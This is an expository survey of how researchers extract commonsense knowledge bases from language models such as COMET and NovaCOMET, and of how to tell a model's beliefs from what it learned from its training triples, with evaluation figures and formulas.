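# Extracting commonsense knowledge bases from language models to inspect what the models believe

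## Commonsense assertions, language models and the problem of implicit knowledge

A commonsense knowledge base is a collection of short statements about the everyday world, such as "a car has wheels" or "people drink when they are thirsty". Researchers first wrote these collections by hand, then asked volunteers or paid workers to write them, then ran programs to extract them from text. A newer source is the language model, the kind of program that underlies chatbots. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, trained one to complete everyday statements, and others have since run such models over thousands of subjects and stored the answers in tables. A reader can search a table, count its rows and combine them, and so find assumptions about nurses or wars that nobody had thought to ask the model about. The main difficulty in reading such a table is telling how far it records what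 the model believes and how far it records only what the model happens to generate.

### What commonsense is, and why texts leave it out

*What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects existing definitions of the term. Most come from the makers of ConceptNet, a large commonsense collection, who defined it as the "millions of basic facts and understandings possessed by most people". Douglas Lenat, whose Cyc project encoded such facts by hand, offered a social test: telling someone a commonsense fact would probably confuse or insult them. One of his examples is "You have to be awake to eat". Do and colleagues distinguish commonsense from knowledge that people look up or learn at school. They count the fact that mountains are high as commonsense, but not the fact that Washington is the capital of the United States. The distinction is unclear in practice, and by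 their count, more than half of the items in CommonsenseQA 2.0, a well-known commonsense test, require the school kind of knowledge.

Some commonsense knowledge is about things and their properties, such as the fact that a car has wheels. There is also commonsense knowledge about people, which takes an if-then form, such as "if someone misses a class, they will probably want the notes."

People rarely write these facts down because they are obvious. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) named the gap between how common something is and how often people write about it "reporting bias", and measured it using counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Phrases such as "my eyes" outnumbered the matching phrases for the spleen by almost 400 to one, though nearly everybody has both organs.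 Part of their explanation is Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which says that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People mention that a pencil is blue, but not that it is yellow. People also prefer interesting topics, and some knowledge is so basic that writers hardly ever state it, such as the fact that you can't grab something out of reach.

Text can convey commonsense knowledge without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person normally has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" presupposes that a dropped glass often breaks. Bosselut and colleagues point out that an extraction program that collects only explicit statements misses this knowledge. A language model trains on the whole text, including its presuppositions, which is the main reason to hope that it has learned commonsense knowledge that nobody stated explicitly.

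A language model may also have picked up the reporting bias in its training text. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models overcome some of the bias that smaller ones amplify. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues the opposite for models that combine images and text. The bias probably affects some kinds of knowledge more than others. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), models rightly give impossible events low probability because text almost never describes them. Models are much worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, which people discuss at length.

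### Triples, and four collections of them

Researchers make commonsense knowledge searchable by storing it as triples. A triple, or assertion, consists of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, (rabbit, AtLocation, meadow) means that you can find rabbits in meadows. The subject and object are free-text phrases, while the relation usually comes from a fixed list, with entries such as UsedFor and Causes. The format is crude because it has no slot for qualifiers such as "usually" or "in winter", so readers have to take (dog, HasA, tail) as a generalization that one tailless dog does not refute.

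ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project in which volunteers contributed everyday facts. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version that adds answers from games designed to collect common knowledge, along with much dictionary material. *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) found that 90% of the 3.4 million English triples in a later version give category membership, synonyms and similar word knowledge. The commonsense part is accurate but sparse. *Materialized Knowledge Bases from Commonsense Transformers* (Nguyen and Razniewski, 2021) notes that the only location it lists for a rabbit is a meadow.

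Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) built *ATOMIC*, which covers social if-then knowledge. Because of reporting bias, they paid crowdworkers to write down this knowledge instead of extracting it from text. They gathered about 24,000 common event phrases from stories, books and other sources and replaced the people in them with placeholders, as in "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment". Up to three workers per event then answered questions in their own words, such as what PersonX wanted to achieve, what PersonX needs to do beforehand and how others feel afterwards. Each worker could give up to four answers per question. Each question became a relation. The prefix x marks the person who acts and o marks others, so xIntent is why PersonX does something and oReact is how others feel about it. For the missed class, a triple in this style would be (PersonX misses class, xWant, to get the notes). Other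 workers checked a sample of the answers and judged 86.2% of them valid.

For ATOMIC 2020, Hwang and colleagues kept the social relations and added physical and event-centred ones. The two largest additions are ObjectUse, which covers both ordinary and odd uses of objects (a popcorn bucket can serve as a hat), and HinderedBy, which records what could hinder an event. They also incorporated 172,000 ConceptNet triples after discarding those a language model could easily supply. They wanted the collection to complement the knowledge already in language models.

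The assertions in Ascent++ were extracted automatically from web text rather than written by people. Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2021), in *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents*, ran a grammatical parser over 365 million English web pages and applied rules that treat each verb as a possible relation and identify its subject and object. For each of about 10,000 subjects, they kept only pages that resemble the subject's Wikipedia article, which separates buses on the road from buses in computer networks. They dropped assertions that occurred fewer than three times, merged paraphrases such as "eats grass" and "feeds on grass", and mapped the results onto ConceptNet's relations. Each assertion has a score for typicality, meaning whether it holds for most instances, and one for saliency, meaning whether it comes to mind readily. For example, sleeping on most nights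 is typical of elephants but hardly worth mentioning, while carrying tourists comes to mind at once even though few elephants do it.

| Collection | Size | Relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet 5.5 | 21 million links, many languages | 36 | (car, UsedFor, driving) |
| ATOMIC | 877,108 triples | 9 | (PersonX makes PersonY's coffee, xNeed, put the coffee in the filter) |
| ATOMIC 2020 | 1.33 million triples | 23 | (bread, ObjectUse, make french toast) |
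| Ascent++ | 2 million triples | 19 | (elephant, AtLocation, the wild) |

None of these collections is close to complete. Nguyen and colleagues compared several of them with 22,600 human-written sentences about the properties of 638 concepts. Using 100 assertions per subject and allowing for slight rewording, they found 12.7% of the sentences in Ascent++ and 5.3% in ConceptNet. The collections have also been filtered. Nguyen and colleagues removed assertions about ethnicity and religion from Ascent++, and Hwang and colleagues had crowdworkers remove prejudiced descriptions of people from some of the ConceptNet relations they reused. This is sensible for most uses, but a model trained on these triples learns from data that lacks some of what an inspector would look for.

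### What a language model computes

A language model turns a stretch of text into a list of probabilities. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any beginning it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. After "You are likely to find a rabbit in a", a good model gives "field" a high probability and "sock" a very low one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

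p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)

To generate text, a program picks a token from the model's list of possible next tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The numbers that determine each token's probability are called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that come next in a huge body of text become more probable.

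Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, which changes the parameters. Someone who wants triples can fine-tune a model on the contents of ConceptNet until it answers a subject and a relation with an object. Prompting changes only the input. A zero-shot prompt states the task, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the new case, as in "A bee lives in a hive. A bear lives in a den. A rabbit lives in a". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, typically used a few dozen examples and listed as an advantage that the model has less opportunity to learn patterns specific to a narrow fine-tuning set. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), zero-shot prompting became far more useful once developers fine-tuned models on human feedback. Fine-tuning a model in order to inspect it alters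 what is being inspected. Prompting avoids this, though the examples in a few-shot prompt can also suggest answers.

Neither method turns the parameters into a list. ConceptNet has a row for (dog, HasA, tail), whereas a model has only a procedure that assigns a probability to any proposed object. The last step of that procedure, the softmax function, makes every probability greater than zero, so there is no natural line between what the model asserts and what it doesn't. Trying every possibility is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 21,000 tokens allows about nine trillion three-token objects for a single subject and relation. Researchers therefore have to sample, by choosing a subject, querying the model and keeping the more probable answers. Nguyen and Razniewski note this limitation in the public web page for one fine-tuned model, which displayed five answers at a time for one subject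 and couldn't be used to count anything across subjects.

The difference matters most for unwelcome content. *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2026) cites (nurse, IsA, female) as an example of a stereotype in ConceptNet. Anyone can find that row and delete it, whereas the same association in a model's parameters is opaque and harder to correct.

### The fill-in-the-blank test

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, an early test of what language models know. LAMA takes a recorded triple, finds a sentence that expresses it, and blanks out the object. The model then ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. The paper says a model knows a fact if it predicts the missing word. The commonsense test used 11,458 ConceptNet triples with one-word objects and the matching sentences written by volunteers. The best model was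 BERT-large, which Google had trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides. Without fine-tuning, it ranked the recorded word first in 19.2% of cases, compared with 4.8% for a baseline that guesses each relation's most frequent objects.

The individual answers are better than that figure suggests. For "Ravens can ___", BERT-large ranked "fly" first and was marked correct. For "A pond is for ___", it ranked swimming, fishing and bathing above "fish", the recorded answer, and was marked wrong. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) objects to this scoring because a question can have several correct answers. Birds, for example, have both legs and eyes. Petroni and colleagues called their results a lower bound because a different wording of the question sometimes worked better.

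Other evidence suggests that such tests can overestimate what a model knows. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reviews experiments in which BERT's accuracy dropped steeply when the testers added a negation or an irrelevant sentence, and others in which it could guess the answer from superficial cues. Petroni and colleagues had acknowledged that BERT might simply have learned which words occur together. If so, a right answer shows less than their definition of knowing implies, and "lower bound" is too generous a description.

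Replacing BERT, which is long obsolete, with a better model would not remove the test's main limit. Every commonsense question came from ConceptNet, so the score measures how much of ConceptNet a model reproduces. The test cannot detect an assumption that no volunteer wrote down, or that every volunteer would have rejected as false, because it has no question about it. An inspector most wants to find those assumptions, which requires letting the model generate objects in bulk for subjects that no one has annotated.

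### Truth, reliable production and representation

Bulk generation yields triples that nobody has verified, and it is easy to read too much into them. A triple may be true of the world, the model may produce it reliably across wordings and settings, and the model may represent it, in the sense that its internal computation treats the statement as true. The first is a matter of fact about the world, the second of the model's behaviour, and the third of its mechanism. Any combination of the three is possible.

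Evaluations usually measure whether assertions are true, but this standard is imprecise. Human judges rate each assertion on a scale from "always or often true" to "makes no sense", and in the evaluation of Ascent++ their agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.33, where 1 is perfect). For somebody studying the model, a false triple can be more informative than a true one, because a false statement that the model repeatedly produces shows something about the model that can't be found in an encyclopedia.

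A model that states a piece of commonsense in response to one prompt may fail to use it in response to another. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave twelve language models everyday tasks with a hidden practical requirement and some distracting numbers. The models often overlooked the requirement, yet they could often produce the relevant piece of commonsense when asked again without the task's framing. A knowledge base extracted from such a model would contain the right triple but would mislead anyone who used it to predict what the model does.

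A model can behave inconsistently towards a single claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on invented documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. To grade such cases, the researchers measure what they call belief depth: whether a model applies a claim in related tasks, whether the claim survives challenge, and whether the model's internal states for it resemble those for true statements.

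In a working, behavioural sense, a model believes a proposition if it affirms the proposition consistently across wordings and settings and draws on it in other answers. Stricter senses also require an internal representation. A freshly extracted triple does not yet meet either standard, because it records only that one model produced a certain object when given one subject and one relation in one wording.

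## Training a language model to complete assertions

Bosselut and colleagues made COMET by fine-tuning GPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018, on an existing collection of triples. A language model fine-tuned in this way is called a knowledge model, and the assertions it learns from are called its training triples. GPT is much smaller than current language models, but later knowledge models kept most of COMET's procedure.

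### From a triple to a training example

A language model reads one sequence of tokens, so the program first joins the three parts of a triple. It turns (take a nap, Causes, have energy) into "take a nap causes have energy". Because phrases differ in length, it adds padding tokens after the subject, and for ConceptNet also after the relation. It represents each token as a list of numbers, the sum of one list for the word and one for its position. These lists pass through GPT's twelve layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position take in information from earlier positions, so the model can use all of "take a nap causes" when it predicts the first word of the object.

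Training makes the recorded object more probable by lowering a quantity called the loss. For a single triple, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the object:

L(s, r, o) = − [ log p(o₁ | s, r) + log p(o₂ | s, r, o₁) + … + log p(oₙ | s, r, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁) ]

Here s and r are the tokens of the subject and the relation, o₁ to oₙ are the n tokens of the object, and p is the probability that the model currently gives to a token, given all the tokens before it. The training program averages the loss over a batch of 64 triples, adjusts the parameters to lower it, and moves to the next batch.

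Suppose GPT at first gives "have" a probability of 0.2 after "take a nap causes", and "energy" 0.1 after "take a nap causes have". With natural logarithms, the loss is −log 0.2 − log 0.1, or about 3.9. If training raises the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, the loss falls to about 1.6.

The loss covers only the object's tokens. Predicting "nap" after "take a" doesn't lower it, so this training doesn't teach the model to propose subjects, and the user has to supply them. The loss also depends on the annotator's exact words. "Feel rested" is just as true of a nap as "have energy", but shifting probability from "have energy" to "feel rested" raises the loss on this triple. Where a collection records several answers to one question, training spreads the probability among them. A knowledge model therefore learns to estimate what an annotator would have written. This is often true, and often what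 GPT would have generated without this training, but the loss doesn't measure either.

For ATOMIC, Bosselut and colleagues used 710,000 training triples and 50,000 batches, enough to show the model each triple four or five times. For ConceptNet, they used 100,000 triples and 100,000 batches, enough for up to 64 passes, which gave the model ample opportunity to memorize the triples. On ConceptNet triples outside the training set, the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. On ATOMIC the equivalent number was eleven, probably because people word motives and reactions in more ways than they word the location of a planet.

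### New symbols or ordinary words

Some relation names, such as "Causes", are English words, but others, such as "xIntent", mean nothing to a model trained on ordinary text. One solution, which Bosselut and colleagues used for ATOMIC, is to add a new symbol to the vocabulary for each relation. Each symbol starts as a set of random numbers, which training gradually makes meaningful. For ConceptNet, they wrote the relations in words, so that IsA became "is a", and trained a second version with symbols for comparison. Human judges accepted 91.7% of the outputs from the version with words and 92.1% from the version with symbols.

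Bosselut and colleagues nevertheless saw individual examples in which words worked better. Apart from facts about birds, the training triples recorded only that a dove can fly. Given the prompt of what a dove symbolizes, the version with words produced "purity", an association that GPT presumably picked up from its original training text, while the version with symbols produced "submarine". One pair of outputs is weak evidence that words work better, and the overall scores don't support that conclusion.

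But with 100,000 triples, a model has plenty of chances to learn what a new symbol means. Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, repeated the comparison with far fewer. They fine-tuned T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, on 3, 30 or 300 triples for each of the 23 relations in ATOMIC 2020. They wrote each relation as a phrase to complete, such as "You are likely to find {} in" for AtLocation. As a control, they shuffled the phrases among the relations. The scores below are BLEU-1, which roughly measures how many of the generated words also occur in human-written objects.

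| Training triples per relation | Matching phrases | New symbols | Shuffled phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.2 | 13.9 | not tested |
| 30 | 31.9 | 18.1 | 15.6 |
| 300 | 39.1 | 25.2 | not tested |

A model trained with phrases on 30 triples per relation beat one trained with symbols on 300. Shuffled phrases did worse than symbols, so the benefit comes from what the phrases mean, not just from using English. A model trained with paraphrases of the original phrases scored 30.5 at 30 triples per relation, close to the 31.9 with the originals, so the choice between sensible wordings made little difference.

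The wording also matters to someone inspecting a model, because it determines what the model's output describes. For xAttr, which describes the person in an event, Da and colleagues' main phrase is "is seen as", and their paraphrase is "An attribute of PersonX is". The first phrase prompts for how others see PersonX, while the second prompts for a trait PersonX has. If the model completes both with "lazy", the table records the same triple, though a reader might draw quite different conclusions from the two completions.

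### What the judges accepted

To test the ATOMIC version, Bosselut and colleagues drew 100 events from the test set, none of which occurred in the training triples, and paired each with all nine relations. For each of the 900 pairs, the model generated an object by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Five crowdworkers judged whether each completed triple was valid. Of their 4,500 verdicts, 77.5% were positive, compared with 86.2% for human-written ATOMIC triples.

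The gap between COMET and the human-written data varies widely by relation. COMET scored 92.2% on how PersonX feels afterwards, against 95.2% for the human-written data. It scored slightly higher than people on what PersonX needs beforehand (85.6% against 82.0%). About nine-tenths of the total gap comes from three relations: the effects on PersonX (53.0% against 83.9%), the effects on others (61.2% against 84.6%) and how others feel (69.8% against 86.1%). A table made with this model would be much more reliable about feelings and motives than about consequences.

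On ConceptNet the judges accepted 91.7% of the greedy outputs, but that test was easier. Its 1,200 questions came from the triples ConceptNet's makers were most confident in, and a test subject could also appear in the training triples. Hwang and colleagues later trained a newer model, BART, on ConceptNet and kept every test subject out of the training data. Their judges accepted 75.5% of its outputs. That study also used a different rating scale and a majority vote of three workers, so the unfamiliar subjects may not account for the whole difference. Still, 75.5% is probably a better guide to how well a knowledge model handles subjects that no annotator has covered.

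Raters can also accept statements that aren't true. Bosselut and colleagues list (PersonX eats red meat, xEffect, gets fat) among the plausible outputs. Plenty of people eat red meat and stay thin, but the statement fits a common assumption, and a rater who shares that assumption will accept it. The same goes for any prejudice that the raters and the training text share.

### One answer or ten

Greedy decoding gives only one object per question. Bosselut and colleagues compared two ways of getting more. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial phrases. It repeatedly extends each one by a token and keeps the best results, then returns all the phrases that remain. Top-k sampling generates each answer separately, drawing each token at random from the k most probable ones, with likelier tokens having a better chance. The table shows the share of positive verdicts on ATOMIC.

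| Decoding method | Answers per question | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 77.5% |
| Beam search, 2 beams | 2 | 63.3% |
| Beam search, 5 beams | 5 | 57.6% |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 10 | 56.5% |
| Top-5 sampling | 5 | 53.3% |
| Top-10 sampling | 10 | 43.6% |

These results all come from the same trained model, so any single accuracy quoted for COMET depends on the decoding method as well as the model. Decoding with ten beams gives a lower accuracy than greedy decoding, but it yields between five and six accepted answers per question instead of less than one. The best of the older neural networks that Sap and colleagues had trained on ATOMIC scored 47.9% with ten beams.

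Answers get worse down the list mainly because the first is usually the one the model ranks as most probable, and each further answer ranks lower. If a question has only two good answers, a list of ten must include bad ones. Sampling does worse than beam search because it can draw a bad token at any step, and one bad token can spoil the phrase, since the model has to continue from it.

Part of the decline is an artefact of ATOMIC. Its annotators could answer "none", for instance when an event has no effect on anyone else. Beam search returns ten different phrases, so "none" can appear only once. When "none" is the right answer, the other nine phrases are usually wrong, so the best possible score for that question is about 10%, while greedy decoding can score 100%. The problem mainly affects the three relations about other people, whose average falls from 70.3% with greedy decoding to 37.1%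 with ten beams. The average for the six relations about PersonX still falls substantially, from 81.1% to 66.1%.

The judges' task also differed by decoding method. They saw greedy outputs one at a time and answered yes or no, but saw the outputs of beam search and sampling as a set and selected the valid ones. A judge in a hurry may leave valid outputs unselected, which would lower the scores for every method except greedy decoding.

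In *TransOMCS*, Zhang, Khashabi and colleagues (2020) tested the ConceptNet version of COMET without either complication. For every setting, they had five workers judge 100 triples individually, and a triple passed if at least four workers found it plausible. The pass rate was 90% with greedy decoding and 44% with ten beams. The samples are small, but the difference is far too large to be sampling error, so most of the decline is real.

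Zhang and colleagues also paired 24,000 subjects with relations at random and asked COMET to complete them. Only 47% of the outputs passed with greedy decoding, and 27% with ten beams. Many random pairs have no sensible completion (a colour doesn't desire anything, for example), but the model supplies an object anyway. The 91.7% on ConceptNet therefore depends partly on the choice of questions, because a person had already found each one worth answering. Senseless pairs are a practical problem for anyone who runs a knowledge model over thousands of subjects.

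### How much was new

A model could score well by repeating its training triples. On the ConceptNet test, 59.25% of COMET's triples did not occur in the training set. Zhang and colleagues also checked against the development data and counted only 34% of the greedy outputs as new.

On ConceptNet, COMET mainly drew new connections between known phrases. Only 3.75% of its outputs had an object that didn't appear as an object in the training set. For example, (driftwood, AtLocation, beach) is a new triple even if "beach" is the recorded location of many other things. Reusing objects isn't a fault in itself, since most sensible locations are places that people have already mentioned. On ATOMIC, every triple was new because all the test events were, but only 9.7% had a new object.

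Some new triples barely differ from those in the training set. For example, COMET produced (doctor, CapableOf, save life), while the training set contained (doctor, CapableOf, save person life). To find out how common this was, Bosselut and colleagues measured the edit distance between each new object and the closest training object for the same subject and relation. This is the number of words added, deleted or replaced to turn one phrase into the other, leaving out very common words, divided by the length of the longer phrase. Scores range from 0 (the same words) to 1 (entirely different words). The doctor example scores one-third because the phrases differ by one word and the longer one has three. More than 75% of the new triples in the development set scored at least one-half.

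This shows that most new triples aren't just old ones with a word missing. They may still mean the same as old ones, though, because the measure compares only words. "Feel rested" and "have energy" are at the maximum distance from each other, and so are "car" and "automobile". A measure of meaning would presumably find fewer new triples.

More novel triples also tend to be less accurate. In *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?*, Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) had already argued that one can't interpret results of this kind without knowing how far the predicted triples are from the training set. They showed that a simple baseline outperformed the best existing method on the more novel triples. Zhang and colleagues found that 58% of COMET's greedy ConceptNet outputs with a new object passed, compared with 90% overall, although the 58% is based on very few triples.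 A high overall acceptance rate can therefore hide poor accuracy on new triples, which are the ones people most want when they extract a knowledge base.

### Later knowledge models

Hwang and colleagues trained COMET's successor on ATOMIC 2020. The training examples had almost the same form as before, with one marker to open the object and another to close it. They compared several models on 5,000 questions about subjects absent from the training triples, using greedy decoding for all of them. Judges accepted 84.5% of the outputs from BART, which has about 400 million parameters. The larger GPT-2 XL reached 72.5% after the same training. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no fine-tuning on triples, reached 73.0% when its prompt contained five solved examples, more than 11 points below BART. *CANDLE* (2024) later used the same completion task to fine-tune LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven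 billion parameters, and again tested the result on ATOMIC 2020.

All these models are limited to questions that a fixed list of relations covers. In *NovaCOMET*, West, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) replaced the relation with a question in plain English. Instead of ATOMIC's xNeed, for example, their format can use "What did PersonX need?" or any other question that suits the situation. They hid a random selection of the three parts (situation, question and answer), or a stretch of words within them, and trained T5 to restore the missing text. The model can therefore also suggest a situation that fits a given question and answer, whereas COMET can only go from subject to object.

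The training data came from other language models. A version of GPT-3 generated about 100,000 everyday situations from 21 prompts, and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, generated ten questions and answers for each. Half the time, it generated only the answer. West and colleagues varied the number, choice and order of the solved examples in the prompt to keep the output from depending too much on particular ones. They obtained about 2.2 million entries for roughly $400, compared with the $40,000 they estimated ATOMIC 2020 had cost.

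The NovaCOMET paper also trains a critic, a separate classifier that learns from 20,000 human judgments to accept or reject generated assertions. Most of these assertions were judged by only one person, and agreement between judges was only fair. The critic gave over half of the generated assertions at least a 99% probability of being plausible. Training NovaCOMET on these alone hardly changed its performance on ATOMIC 2020 questions, where it scored 0.85 out of 1 with or without the filter. Flan-T5, a general model of the same size, scored 0.76. Each score is based on only 100 examples, so the advantage over Flan-T5 is probably real but its size is uncertain.

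Open questions make the entries in a table harder to count. The data contain more than 800,000 different questions, many of which are rewordings of one another. Someone who wants to compare the effects the model gives for divorce and for marriage must first decide which questions are about effects, whereas a fixed relation already groups those answers together. West and colleagues had to group even the 100 most frequent questions by hand.

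By this stage, researchers were copying knowledge from a general model into a knowledge model they could study. One reason West and colleagues gave for the project was that anyone could audit a table of ChatGPT's answers, even though only OpenAI could examine its training. The table is better evidence of what ChatGPT assumes than NovaCOMET is, because NovaCOMET's answers combine what T5 learned from its original training text with what GPT-3.5 wrote. Prompting alone produced the table, so a researcher who wants to inspect a general model doesn't need to train a knowledge model.

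## Telling the model's knowledge from that of its training triples

Anyone who uses a knowledge model has to work out where its answers come from. A model fine-tuned on ConceptNet may produce (nurse, IsA, female) because it learned the association during pretraining on general text, or because ConceptNet contains the triple. Only an association from pretraining is evidence about the original language model. The acceptance rates that researchers usually report don't distinguish the two sources, because judges rate a triple the same way wherever it came from.

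### Fine-tuning as an interface

Hwang and colleagues tentatively suggested that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model an interface, meaning a way to express as triples what it learned in pretraining. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL gave acceptable answers to only 36.6% of their ATOMIC 2020 questions. On HinderedBy questions, it scored 1.3%, while the fine-tuned BART scored 85%. They reasoned that BART's representation of the test subjects must come from pretraining, because those subjects were absent from the training triples. They called for research to separate the interface from the knowledge.

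If fine-tuning teaches only an interface to knowledge the model already has, a few examples should be enough. When Da and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on only three triples per relation, 69 in total, judges accepted 75.7% of its answers, compared with 86.4% when the same model was trained on the full set. The accepted answers included (nail, AtLocation, in wall) and (PersonX wants to learn how to sing, xWant, to take voice lessons). The 69 random triples are very unlikely to have taught T5 where nails are found.

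*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains how so few examples can have such a large effect. Someone who asks "What is 2 + 2?" could want "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". A model that can produce all of these needs only one example to pick out the kind of answer the user wants. When Da and colleagues asked GPT-3 where to find a nail, it answered "hammer", which is a sensible association but the wrong kind of answer.

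*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) showed that a model can learn an interface for retrieving facts separately from the facts themselves. The researchers trained one copy of a small language model on the capitals of invented countries written as plain statements, and another copy on the same capitals in five formats, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies on a new set of invented countries, using only statements. Both could complete "The capital of X is" for the new countries. Given "- Capital of X:", a format that neither copy had seen, the copy first trained only on statements almost never produced the capital, while the copy trained on five formats did so for 97.7% of the countries. Even wrong capitals in the first stage helped, raising average accuracy on two unfamiliar formats from 1.2% to 68.1%.

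GPT-2 XL's 1.3% on HinderedBy may therefore reflect the format of the question more than ignorance of what hinders people. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier research consistent with this, in which models learned new facts slowly during fine-tuning and may mainly have become better at extracting facts from pretraining. A model could still learn facts from hundreds of thousands of triples as well.

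### What more triples add

GPT-2 XL fits the interface view much less well than T5. In the study by Da and colleagues, judges rated answers to ATOMIC 2020 questions, and the table shows the share they accepted.

| Model | No examples | Three examples per relation | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36.6% | 40.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-3 | 39.9% | 71.7% (in the prompt) | not tested |
| T5-11B | not tested | 75.7% | 86.4% |

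Three triples per relation improved GPT-2 XL by less than 4 points, and the rest of the training set added another 32. GPT-2 XL may have known less than T5 and learned the missing knowledge from the triples, or it may have known a good deal and needed more examples to learn how to express it in the triple format. Acceptance rates are compatible with both explanations. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns against assuming that fine-tuning only brings out existing abilities, since good examples can also teach the model behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

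Full training partly teaches a model the annotators' phrasing. Judges accepted slightly more answers from T5 trained on 69 triples than from the fully trained GPT-2 XL, but GPT-2 XL's answers shared far more words with the human-written objects (a BLEU-1 score of 40.7, against 24.2 for T5). Evaluating knowledge models only by word overlap will therefore favour those that reproduce the wording of the training collection, which is the opposite of what someone inspecting a model's beliefs wants.

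Donoway and colleagues propose a way to quantify how much a model takes from its training examples. They call it excess description length:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum is large if the model at first predicted the training examples badly and then learned something from them that generalizes. A small sum combined with high accuracy suggests that the model already had the ability. Learning the answer format causes an early spike in the measure, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. This is of limited help with triples, because the annotators' style is part of the answer.

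### Which parameters change

Da and colleagues also examined what fine-tuning changed inside T5. T5's encoder processes the subject and relation, and its decoder generates the object. Both have layers containing attention and a feed-forward network, a block of parameters that processes each position separately. Earlier research suggests that feed-forward networks hold much of what a model learns in pretraining. If fine-tuning added knowledge, one might expect large changes in these networks.

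The parameters form matrices, which are tables of numbers. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, let A be its values before fine-tuning and B its values afterwards. The simplest measure is the average absolute change per parameter:

d = (1/mn) Σᵢⱼ |Bᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ|

This misses whether the numbers changed relative to one another, so Da and colleagues also measured the angle between each row's old and new direction:

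a = (1/mπ) Σᵢ arccos( Aᵢ · Bᵢ / (‖Aᵢ‖ ‖Bᵢ‖) )

A row that changes from (3, 4) to (6, 8) has an average change of 3.5 but an angular score of 0, because it doubles in length without changing direction. A row that changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has an average change of 1 but an angular score of 0.5, which is a quarter turn. The last measure is how concentrated the changes are. Da and colleagues sorted the parameters from least to most changed and plotted the running share of the total change against the share of parameters. The area under this curve is one-half if every parameter changes equally, and close to zero if a few parameters account for nearly all the change.

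Most of the change was in the decoder, especially its later layers. The attention key and value matrices changed more than the feed-forward networks. In larger models, a smaller share of the feed-forward parameters accounted for the change. Da and colleagues concluded that T5 had learned how to express common sense as triples without needing to modify its stored knowledge.

This is weaker evidence than the 75.7% acceptance rate. A small change can have a large effect, and Da and colleagues point to feed-forward matrices with a low average change but a large change of angle. The patterns also looked similar whether they wrote relations as phrases or as new symbols, although the phrases produced much better answers, so the patterns evidently miss much of what a model has learned. The analysis stops at 300 triples per relation, or 6,900 in total, and the changes in the decoder grew with the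 number of triples, so it can't show that training on all of ATOMIC 2020 leaves a model's stored knowledge unchanged.

### A model that has seen only triples

To test what pretraining contributes, Bosselut and colleagues trained a model with the same design as COMET from random parameters, so it learned all its English from the triples. On ConceptNet, judges accepted 83.5% of its answers, compared with 91.7% of COMET's. On ATOMIC, with ten beams, they accepted 49.5%, compared with 56.5% of COMET's. Judging by these figures, pretraining seems to contribute rather little.

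On ConceptNet, the model without pretraining did well largely by repeating training triples. About 64% of its outputs were copies, compared with 41% of COMET's. Repetition worked because the test set closely resembled the training set. When Jastrzębski and colleagues had people compare the two sets, 65% of the test triples were minor rewordings of a training triple with the same relation. For example, the test set contained (egg, IsA, food) and the training set contained (egg, IsA, type of food). Rewordings under a different relation brought the total to 87%. In a random sample of ConceptNet the total was only 31%, so the problem came mainly from testing on high-confidence triples.

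If judges accepted every triple copied from the training data, then by a rough calculation they accepted about 54% of the new triples from the model without pretraining and 86% of COMET's. The gap between the two models would then be about 32 points on new triples, compared with 8 points on all triples.

The two models' answers about mangoes show what pretraining contributed. The training set's only triple about mangoes was (mango, UsedFor, salsa). COMET produced (mango, IsA, fruit), while the model without pretraining produced (mango, IsA, spice), a reasonable guess about something people put in salsa. COMET presumably learned that mangoes are fruit from GPT's original training text. A reader who found the wrong answer in an extracted table might mistake it for a strange belief of the language model.

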